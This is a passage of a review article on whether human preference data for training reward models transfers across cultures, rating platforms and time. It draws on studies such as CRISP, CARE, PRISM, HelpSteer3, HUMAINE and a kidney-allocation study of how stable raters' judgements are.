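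In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained reward models specifically on cultural norms. They collected 1,629 written norms and used language models to turn them into 4,192 social situations from 19 cultures. Each situation hints at a norm without stating it. Other language models suggested what to do, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded each suggestion from 1 to 5, using the written norm as a reference. The researchers then turned these grades into preference labels. Members of the cultures didn't supply the labels, but in a sample, GPT's grades agreed with human annotators' grades about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

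The researchers compared reward models by having each one pick the best of 16 answers. NormCompass is their own test, and CultureForest is a separate benchmark of cultural situations.

| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass, 1 to 5 | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.6 billion | 3.60 | 54.5 |
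| Skywork V2 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

The smaller CRISP model beat a general model more than a hundred times its size on both tests. The NormCompass results make CRISP look better than it is, because the same GPT model graded the test and created the training labels. CultureForest is better evidence because it has its own grading procedure. On that test, all seven general models that Yuan and colleagues tested did worse than random choice, and each did worse with 16 answers to choose from than with eight. These models seem to slightly favor wrong answers, since they would do about as well as random choice if their scores were unrelated to the norms.

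An example suggests why. Under the written norm for German workplace farewells, the person leaving should open the gift in front of the group. One answer recommended this, while another suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private. General reward models preferred the second answer, probably because it sounds more considerate.

This is a real failure, but it doesn't show that Germans and Americans prefer different answers. An American about to leave a job in Munich wants the same advice a German would. Since the question names the culture and a written norm determines the answer, any rater who knows the norm should choose the same answer. The general models lack knowledge of the norm, which a developer can supply from reference material without recruiting German raters. Most of CARB also tests knowledge of this kind, but its questions about values come closer to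 measuring preferences because they draw on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

Written norms also make a culture look more uniform than it is. Some Germans surely open their presents at home, and Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the norms as rules for everyone in a group.

### What native speakers added

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and 31,700 answers, mostly from nine language models. Nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. When additional native speakers rated a sample, they agreed closely with the first group.

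Guo and colleagues used these ratings to train language models without a separate reward model. They compared these models with ones trained on general preference data, most of it translated from English. On new questions, GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 against a human reference, and its scores closely matched those of native annotators. The table gives results for Chinese questions.

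| Training data | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 |
| UltraFeedback (translated) | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 |
| OpenOrca (translated) | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 |
| HelpSteer3 (human ratings) | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 |
| CARE | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 |

Training on the native ratings worked best for all three models, and general preference data made Gemma worse. The advantage was small for Qwen, a Chinese company's model that already did well. In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback data helped Llama as much as CARE did. CARE also differs from the general datasets in its questions as well as its raters, so its advantage may not come from the raters alone. A dataset of questions about Chinese culture would probably help even if well-informed foreigners had rated the answers.

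Another of their experiments is easy to misread for the same reason. It tests transfer between topics, not between groups of raters, because the annotators were native Chinese and Arabic speakers whether the questions were about their own culture or foreign ones. The researchers trained Llama on the same number of comparisons about the local culture, about foreign cultures, or split evenly between the two. Training on foreign comparisons alone lowered its scores on local questions, and the mixture did best.

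Much of CARE also tests knowledge. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to its questions without looking them up. Chinese speakers knew the answers to 96% of the questions about social norms but only 50% of those about cultural entities, such as particular places or dishes. A reward model that fails on questions about cultural entities may lack facts that many locals don't know either.

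### PRISM: live conversations with people born in 75 countries

Much of the later work on differences between raters uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they had 1,500 participants talk to 21 language models. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something related to their values, and two about a controversial subject. Participants chose their own prompts. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

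PRISM links every rating to an anonymous profile of the participant, which most earlier datasets lacked, so both Imai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues could use it to compare groups of raters. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) has since used it to fine-tune reward models for seven countries.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, overall and by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because even random groups of 100 participants ranked the top ten models quite differently from one another. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which left at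 most 900 for the rest of the world.

Two regions could also rank models differently because their participants asked about different things, even if they would have judged the same answers identically. The Zephyr model did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region did. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", and participants still disagreed about the answers. But PRISM has few such clusters, because its participants wrote their own prompts.

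Everyone in PRISM spoke English and worked on the same crowdsourcing platform. An English-speaking crowdworker in Chile may have more in common with one in Israel than with most Chileans, so PRISM could understate differences between countries.

### Why similar answers hide different tastes

Raters can only reveal a preference if the replies they compare differ on it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that refers to their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, both groups pick the best-written one.

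Suppose raters in two countries value clarity equally, but religious language adds one point of utility in the first country and subtracts one in the second. When two answers contain equal amounts of religious language, its effect cancels in the utility formula. If one of them is clearer by one point of utility, 73% of raters in both countries choose it, and a reward model from the first country transfers perfectly. When the answers are equally clear and only one is religious, 73% choose the religious answer in the first country but only 27% do in the second. The model's measured accuracy in the second country depends on how many such pairs the test contains.

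| Contested pairs in the test | Borrowed model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| 5% | 71% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |

A developer who saw 71% against 73% would conclude that the model had transferred, even though it gets every question about religion backwards.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often real candidate answers are this uniform. They used two dimensions that researchers derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and sampled answers from 21 language models. In English, a set of four answers from the same model included at least one traditional answer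 only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the randomness of the models' word choice did not reliably make the answers more varied on these dimensions.

They then tested whether a language model could learn a preference for one end of a dimension from such answers. GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers, say, the more traditional answer, and labelled candidate answers to the PRISM prompts. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely changed the trained model's values. In most cases, the trained model beat the untrained one only about as often as chance would predict. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on these answers beat the untrained one about 70% to 90% of the time. Real people's preferences would be harder to learn because they are less consistent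 than the simulated rater's, but the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers because nothing else changed.

Their new dataset, Community Alignment, uses candidates of this more varied kind. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. Researchers can therefore compare countries on identical choices, and the dataset is suitable for training a reward model on four countries and testing it on the fifth.

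Varied candidates also contain more contested choices than ordinary use does, so a transfer index from Community Alignment would probably understate how well a reward model borrowed from another group ranks the answers chatbots write today. A developer who only wants to pick the clearest of four similar answers can use a reward model that is inaccurate about users' religious preferences. But users who want a religious answer will rarely see one, and their ratings of the answers they do see won't reveal the problem.

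### Between countries or within them?

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts in a local language (people in India could also see them in English) and chose among four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

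The populations differed less than talk of national cultures usually suggests. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, and a substantial share of people leaned towards each combination of values. The language models differed from all five populations: in English, nearly all of their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

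On this reading, the important differences are between people in the same country, so a separate reward model for each country would help little. A single score still couldn't satisfy Brazilians who disagree with each other. PRISM also found disagreement among Americans, who picked the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when choosing among answers from four models.

But the survey probably exaggerates the variation within countries. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person made only about seven choices on each. Someone who clicked at random could end up with any combination of values, and a country of random clickers would also cluster around the balanced answers. So noise widens the spread within each country and makes the countries look more alike. Separating disagreement from noise would require asking the same people again.

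Small differences between countries can also have large effects once a developer trains a language model on them. Suppose 55% of raters in one country prefer a secular answer and 45% do in another, a gap that would hardly show in a plot of individual scores. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either answer would give the secular one 88% of the time after training on the first country's preferences, and 12% of the time after training on the second's. When opinion is close to evenly divided, as it seems to be on these values, the choice of country matters a great deal, even if most of the disagreement is within countries. Whichever country is chosen, the model would usually give the answer that 45% of its raters like less. Age and politics also divide raters within a country.

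The best way to group raters may depend on the question. CARE's annotators agreed closely about whether an answer fitted their culture, although some of this agreement must come from the weaker models making obvious mistakes. If people from the same country agree about customs but disagree about religion, grouping raters by country would work well for questions about customs but poorly for questions about religion.

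### Which kinds of prompt transfer?

**Correctness and clarity** seem to transfer best. In M-RewardBench, the ten best models lost only about two points on reasoning questions, which have checkable answers, compared with about six on chat and on safety. Almost all of the chat loss came from three models, which lost 17 points on average. The other seven, all chatbots, lost less than two. PRISM participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54. However, their survey answers only weakly predicted what they cared about in conversation, and people who all want facts may disagree about what the facts are.

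In CARB, all the reward models did well on safety, which there mostly means avoiding toxic language. But refusals lowered PRISM participants' ratings and caused most of the disagreements with native speakers in M-RewardBench. A reward model may therefore recognise toxic language in any country and still misjudge how often people there want a chatbot to refuse.

**Norms and politics.** General reward models do poorly on social norms, mostly because they lack the relevant knowledge. Of the four areas CARB covers, values had the lowest results and the least consistent ones between cultures. Evidence about politics is indirect. The survey's value dimensions correlate with common political divides, and PRISM's rankings changed when conversations turned to controversial subjects, but neither study trained a reward model on one country's political judgements and tested it on another's.

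**Style.** *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested taste in writing with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. It excluded texts with factual or grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained experts, four for English and seven native Mandarin speakers for Chinese, provided the labels by scoring stories, poems, speeches and other texts for creativity and style. The table gives average results for each type of model.

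| Type of model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models | 52% | 53% |
| Three reward models that reason before choosing | 67% | 62% |
| Fourteen general chatbots | 55% | 52% |

The ordinary reward models did barely better than guessing in either language. Two of them have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out raises the average only to 54%. The best model, one of those that reason before judging, scored 82% in English and 73% in Chinese.

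That nine-point gap is hard to interpret, because the prompts and the experts differed between the languages and there was no local Chinese model for comparison. The ordinary reward models had a more basic problem, since they had hardly learned the English experts' taste. Eleven experts may also not share the general public's tastes in either language.

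## Do preferences gathered from one platform's users hold for another's?

Developers usually find raters through a platform, such as a public website, a crowdwork company or a forum, and each platform has its own users, tasks and rules. When a reward model predicts users' choices well on one platform and badly on another, the users may have different tastes, or similar people may be judging different answers under different instructions.

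### Volunteers, crowdworkers, contractors and voters

On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, volunteers type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote. Crowdworkers do similar tasks for pay through companies such as Prolific, which recruited the participants for HUMAINE. Contracted annotators, such as those for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, work for a firm that selects and checks them. Forum voters don't work for AI developers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as containing 385,000 comparisons between comments that people wrote on 18 Reddit forums.

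| Raters | Example | Who writes the prompt | What they judge | Pay and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Chatbot Arena | The rater | Two chatbots' answers | No pay, few checks |
| Crowdworkers | HUMAINE | The rater | Two chatbots, over at least three exchanges | £9 an hour, automatic warnings for low effort |
| Contracted annotators | HelpSteer3 | Other chatbot users | Two answers, with a written reason for the choice | Pay, entry requirements, several people per comparison |
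| Forum voters | Stanford Human Preferences | Other forum users | Comments by people | No pay, no instructions |

Forum votes need the most interpretation. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the Stanford dataset counts a comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still scored higher. Even then, many voters may have read only one of the two comments.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that chatbot users have little incentive to label carefully and may click at random, whereas a company can monitor the annotators it hires. But hired annotators may know nothing about the topic, while the user who wrote the prompt at least knows what they wanted.

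### One dataset, two groups of annotators

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by two pools of raters, totaling more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. One company, Scale AI, recruited annotators for general, science and coding prompts. Another, Translated, recruited annotators for prompts in 13 languages, such as Chinese, Korean and French. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language they judged.

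The two groups also used the rating scale differently. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. The coding prompts came from the same older collection, yet Scale AI's annotators gave strong judgements on those too. This suggests that the difference came from the company rather than the prompts, although differences in quality may be more obvious in code.

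Reward models trained on the two parts also behaved differently. In one test, each model had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one. When both were short, the English model chose correctly 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the incorrect answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model only to 78.3%. A developer who adopted the English model would therefore also adopt its bias toward long answers. The annotators, prompts and languages all differ between the two parts, so the comparison can't identify the cause of this bias.

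The judgements in HelpSteer3 agree closely, partly because the researchers filtered them for agreement. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best. They dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. Filtering can also change the majority view. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) excluded highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

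### Reward models scored on another platform's choices

The most useful direct test is in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. For comparison, Le, Cao and colleagues also trained reward models on the original labels of several datasets and tested each one on the others. Each result can therefore be compared with that of a model trained on the dataset being tested, a baseline most such tests lack. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three training runs.

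| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (contracted annotators) | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (crowdworkers) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model was 11 percentage points better than chance at predicting the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, and the local model was 22.6 points better, so the HelpSteer3 model achieved about half of the local model's gain. In the other direction, the share was about 60%. This share is the transfer index calculated with accuracy instead of log-likelihood. A Qwen model of the same size gave similar results.

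The type of rater doesn't seem to be the main problem. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, yet the model trained on them predicted the choices of HelpSteer3's human annotators better than the model trained on labels from Anthropic's human crowdworkers did. UltraFeedback is also closer to HelpSteer3 in answer length. Its preferred answers average 275 tokens (words or pieces of words) and HelpSteer3's average 389, compared with 56 in Anthropic's data. A general preference for longer answers can't explain the losses, because the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of comparisons in all three datasets. Le and colleagues caution that prompts, answers and labelling rules all differ between the datasets at once, so their test can't isolate a cause.

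Judgements of harmlessness transferred better than judgements of helpfulness. Across the Llama and Qwen models, using a model trained on another dataset instead of the local one lowered accuracy by an average of 8.4 points on helpfulness but only 2.0 on harmlessness. Llama models trained on two other harmlessness datasets scored 93% and 96% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 89% for the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. But that model scored about 8 and 10 points below the local models on the other two datasets.

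Reward models trained on forum votes have varied in how well they predict votes on another platform. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums and tested how well each predicted Chatbot Arena votes. The Stack Exchange model was right 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum scored 62.9%, so votes on mathematics answers were about as useful for predicting Arena votes as votes on all topics. The paper reports no model trained on Arena votes for comparison, so these figures don't show how much accuracy was lost by training on forum votes instead.

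Training on more forum data, up to 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons, kept making the models better at spotting deliberate errors but not at predicting Arena votes. *WorldPM* suggests that a conflict over style may be the reason, because its models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while Arena voters still rewarded both. Fitting new weights for length, lists, headings and bold text to each test set changed the predictions noticeably for Arena votes but hardly at all for an earlier HelpSteer dataset with trained annotators. Part of the problem therefore lay in the weights given to these few features.

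*DualEval* (2026) suggests that reward models can predict Arena votes on at least some general prompts with well over 60% accuracy. It tested a public and a proprietary reward model on Arena comparisons with a clear winner. The public model was right on 59.6% of 376 general prompts and 70.8% of 120 mathematics prompts, while the proprietary one was right on 74.2% and 87.5%. These results would be a test of transfer only if neither model had learned from Arena votes.

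### HUMAINE: age matters most within one platform

Even a single platform's users may not share one set of preferences. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topic, and each message went to two unnamed chatbots at once. The median conversation had six turns, and the median session lasted about 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall.

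To turn these choices into rankings, the researchers used an extended Bradley-Terry model:

advantage of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (group adjustments for A − group adjustments for B) / √3

The adjustments depend on the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single one. The chance that A wins is exp(advantage) divided by the sum of exp(advantage), exp(−advantage) and a constant for ties. The model is hierarchical, so it pulls each group's adjustments towards the average unless the data clearly support a difference.

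Suppose chatbot A's skill exceeds chatbot B's by 0.2, and evenly matched chatbots tie 10% of the time. A participant with no group adjustments would pick A 54% of the time and B 36%. If the adjustments for older people favour B by 0.5, older people would pick A 41% of the time and B 49%. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted each group's adjustments by its share of the census population.

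Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. But a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

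Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. But chance affects ethnic and political groups too, and the 22 groups were similar in size, so the larger shift for age is probably real. Participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the shift may partly reflect what older people asked about as well as their taste.

Participants' judgments also depended on what they were asked. They declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner but 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it interacted and twelfth for trust. Both rankings come from the same people and the same conversations, so the ten-place difference must be due to the question or to chance.

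Prolific ran HUMAINE and sells access to participants like these, so it benefits if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples. HUMAINE also ranks chatbots and doesn't test a reward model. A reward model trained on younger people's choices could still predict most older people's choices, especially when one answer is clearly better. However, a developer who knows raters' ages can reweight their comparisons, although older people on Prolific may be unusually comfortable with online surveys.

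### Why marketing professionals of different ages agreed

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) found no significant differences by age or gender in how voters ranked 16 language models. Industry organisations invited marketing and advertising professionals to compare the models' short ideas for 100 brands, and 678 volunteers cast 11,012 votes. Preferences differed somewhat by country, with Australians and Britons tending to prefer DeepSeek Chat and Americans OpenAI's o3.

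One likely reason is that the ideas were under 50 words long and volunteers didn't converse with the models, so differences in patience, tone or formatting had little chance to matter. Another is that a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old in advertising may have learned similar standards for a good campaign through professional training, which two members of the public of those ages don't share.

The benchmark may also have been unable to detect an age effect. The best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time, so the models differed little. If the oldest volunteers cast 500 votes, each model would appear in about 63 of their comparisons, and its win rate would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Since most win rates were between 45% and 55%, even a substantial change in order could be indistinguishable from chance. The lack of a significant age effect here is therefore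 weak evidence against HUMAINE's result.

### People, prompts or answers?

Researchers can isolate the effect of the raters by showing different raters the same answers. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used another language model to mark which answer in 10,000 of these pairs was wordier, more formatted and so on, then measured how strongly each kind of rater favoured each trait. They did the same for 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. On their scale, zero means no preference. A score of 0.30 for wordiness would mean that raters chose the wordier answer 65% of the time, if every pair contained one.

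| Trait | Arena volunteers | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 on MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

Experts and non-experts liked the same things, to slightly different degrees. For wordiness and conciseness, the gap between the two datasets was at least twice as large as the gap between experts and non-experts, so expertise can't account for most of it. The datasets also have different prompts and answers, and their raters declare ties at different rates, which matters because ties lower the score. In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found similar preferences for wordy, confident and factual answers, but raters liked polite language more and casual language less. This may be because PRISM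 focuses on values and controversial subjects.

Studies of Chatbot Arena also found moderate differences between kinds of rater. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), experts judged some of the same comparisons as the site's volunteers. Volunteers agreed with experts 73% to 83% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to volunteers overlooking factual errors, but they had asked the experts to check facts with a search engine, so the result reflects instructions as well as expertise. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of a related site for questions about images, reports that, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77%.

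Agreement can be much lower on open-ended questions. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that even conscientious annotators with clear guidelines often disagreed about answers to subjective research questions. Such disagreement lowers the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach, whether it was trained on ratings from the same platform or another.

Instructions can change people's choices without changing their tastes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to follow a particular model of preference made their choices fit that model better. HelpSteer3's coding annotators were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 54.8%, barely above chance, on one coding benchmark that counts only correctness. Because the annotators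 and the benchmark used different criteria, the low score isn't clear evidence that the annotators' preferences fail to transfer.

The rating format may also matter. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples in which scoring answers one at a time led to a different preference from comparing them side by side. In one example, raters who compared the two answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so these examples alone can't show whether the difference came from the format or from the raters' tastes.

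Topics also differ between platforms. Coding makes up 22% of HelpSteer3, while 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations involved technical assistance. According to *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people asking about computer science mostly want accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while those asking about the arts care more about creativity and humour. Two platforms with identical users could therefore show different average preferences. This is less serious than a difference in taste, because a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn what people want for each topic if its training data cover that topic.

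Raters can express preferences only about the answers they are shown. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. The distinction matters for a comparison of flattery on three platforms by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one.

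| Data | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Arena's volunteers both chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The crowdworkers' overall preference for agreement seems slightly stronger only because the pairs they compared differed in agreeableness more often. In Community Alignment, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 52% of the pairs that differed, so pairs with equally agreeable answers explain only part of that dataset's weaker overall preference.

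The largest disagreement was over moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Arena volunteers favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that volunteers may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. The groups also saw different claims and answers. If both judged the same answers to the same claims under the same instructions, any difference beyond chance would come from the raters themselves.

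## Do reward models go out of date?

A travel model can lose accuracy over the years, as the 1971 model of Nagoya's commuters did. A reward model could too, if raters' tastes change. It could also lose accuracy while tastes stay the same, because chatbots keep changing and start to give kinds of answers that were not in its training data. Both effects are hard to measure because raters often contradict themselves within days, before their tastes have had much time to change.

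### Asking the same rater twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". Someone picking at random from the five options on the form would repeat their preference about 40% of the time, so slight preferences were only modestly more reliable than guesses. The researchers left slight preferences out when they tested reward models.

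*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines PRISM participants who happened to rate the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another.

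The paper treats these as different problems. The first rater probably had no preference about greetings and gave a number because the form required one. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. The second may have had real but conflicting views, seeing the answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another. A Bradley-Terry model treats both as noise. A developer can safely discard ratings of greetings, but conflicting views about neutrality contain some information about what people want.

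Rewording a question can also change the answer. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, an annotator's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency may not average out. Part of this link may come from the scale, since an annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

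### Choosing between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how judgements change over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise.

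The researchers planned five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The most careless participants had probably dropped out or failed the attention checks, so the study may understate how inconsistent people are.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other, and when their own choices depended on many features. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise. But a logit model with fixed tastes and constant noise also predicts more changes on hard comparisons. In that model, a participant picks the patient with lower utility 5% of the time when the gap is three points, and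 27% of the time when it is one point.

To look for changes in the tastes themselves, the researchers fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session. They then measured how often two of a person's models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). A model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so two sessions' models would disagree somewhat even if the person's tastes hadn't changed. But that imprecision shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, so the decline is weak evidence that tastes did change.

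Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by how stable their answers and fitted models were, with 147 people in the most stable group and 153 in the least stable. They trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on held-out choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group. This is little evidence about whether reward models go out of date, because the training and test choices came from the same period.

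In a second test, the researchers trained a network on one session and used it to predict answers in later sessions. For the least stable group, the error grew significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four settings (after the first, third and fourth sessions). The growth was slow, with each doubling of the number of questions since the first session adding slightly less than one percentage point in the researchers' regression. Either these participants' tastes were changing or their answers were becoming more erratic. Training a network on a later session could distinguish the two. If it predicted other answers from that session as badly as the earlier network did, erratic answers would be the likely cause.

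### Moral learning or fatigue?

Over the sessions, participants with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. Deciding 60 such cases is tiring, and a tired participant may look only at one feature, such as the years of life gained. Or the participant may have learned from facing one hard case after another that this feature is what really matters.

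If the cause is fatigue, an AI system should follow the earlier answers, which the person gave after considering everything on the screen, but if it is moral learning, the system should follow the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so recording more choices of the same kind would not show which is right. Varying the number of cases people judge each day might. If people who judged 10 cases a day simplified their decisions as much as people who judged 60, fatigue would be a less plausible explanation.

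The least stable group is even harder to interpret. Its members may not have settled views yet, may prefer to weigh each case separately, or may be answering carelessly. Keswani and colleagues report that the importance these people gave to each feature shifted strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. That correlation is misleading because the total adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never go down and would rise even if all the changes were estimation error.

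Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but people don't always describe their own decisions accurately. Participants who relied on only a few features tended to say that more had mattered.

Developers should give raters' recent answers more weight if they think the raters are learning, but average over all the answers if they think the raters are being inconsistent. The kidney study can't show how often either explanation is right for chatbots. Its participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and it lasted less than two weeks, which is too short to detect the slow changes that made travel models inaccurate.

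### The same raters two years later

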